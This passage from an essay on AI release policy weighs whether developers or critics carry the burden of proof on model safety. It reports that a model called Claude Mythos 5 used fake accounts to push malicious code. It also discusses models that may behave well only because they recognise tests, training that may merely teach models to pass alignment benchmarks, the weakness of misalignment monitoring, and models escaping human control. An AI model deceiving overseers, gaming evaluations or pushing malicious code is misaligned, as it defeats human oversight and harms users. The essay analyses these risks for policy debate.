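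Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of testing. Both explanations predict clean results, so testers can't decide between them by running more tests of the same kind and would have to vary how much each test looks like a test. METR (2026) had raised the problem in a February review, months before the incident. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether awareness of testing had weakened the assessment of Opus 4.6. That assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

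### Who carries the burden of proof

If a developer knew the probability of danger, it could compare the expected losses from releasing the model with those from withholding it. When nobody can estimate that probability well, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Either the developer must show that the model is safe enough before releasing it, or the release can go ahead unless someone shows that the model is dangerous.

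The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer starts from the fact that a developer can correct an unnecessary delay by releasing the model later, but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. The developer also chooses the tests and holds most of the evidence. If it could release a model whenever the tests were inconclusive, it would have little reason to improve them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are now too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

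Some critics say that Anthropic used to accept this burden and no longer does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy. One is that version 3 of the policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause, but that freedom doesn't oblige it to pause when the evidence is insufficient.

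No finite number of tests can prove that a model will never do harm, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If developers had to rule out every such danger, no capable model would qualify for release, however safe it was, so the rule would not distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Withholding a model also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from faster medical research, even if nobody can identify them.

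In a reply that Mowshowitz also reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's strategy works far better if it is at the frontier. The strategy is to show that a company can build AI responsibly, so that others have to match its standards. On this view, a careful developer that stops alone gives up its influence while less careful ones carry on, so the total risk may not fall and could rise. Amodei also defends the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

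Competition is a strong argument against one company stopping alone, but not against a rule that binds every company. Cotra favours shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries, which would remove the disadvantage of being careful. But Cotra thinks nobody knows enough to write them yet, and that companies and outside investigators should first publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Until such standards exist, companies can use the argument to justify almost any release, since some competitor might always be worse.

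The argument from impossibility rules out demanding certainty, but not demanding that a developer state in advance what rate of harm it will accept and which results would show that a model exceeds it. Mowshowitz finds no such statement in Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's second threshold for biological weapons. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, neither side can tell whether anyone has met the burden of proof.

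The right default also depends on what the developer would do about an undetermined result. When safeguards are effective and impose little burden, as the biological classifiers were meant to, it is reasonable to require the developer to use them unless it can rule out the danger. Withholding a model altogether is much more burdensome, so there is a better case for asking for some evidence of danger first. Misalignment is the hardest case because the main safeguard is monitoring the model's actions. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August report. The weaker the monitoring, the closer the developer comes to having only two options, releasing the model or withholding it, with no reliable estimate of the danger to guide the choice.
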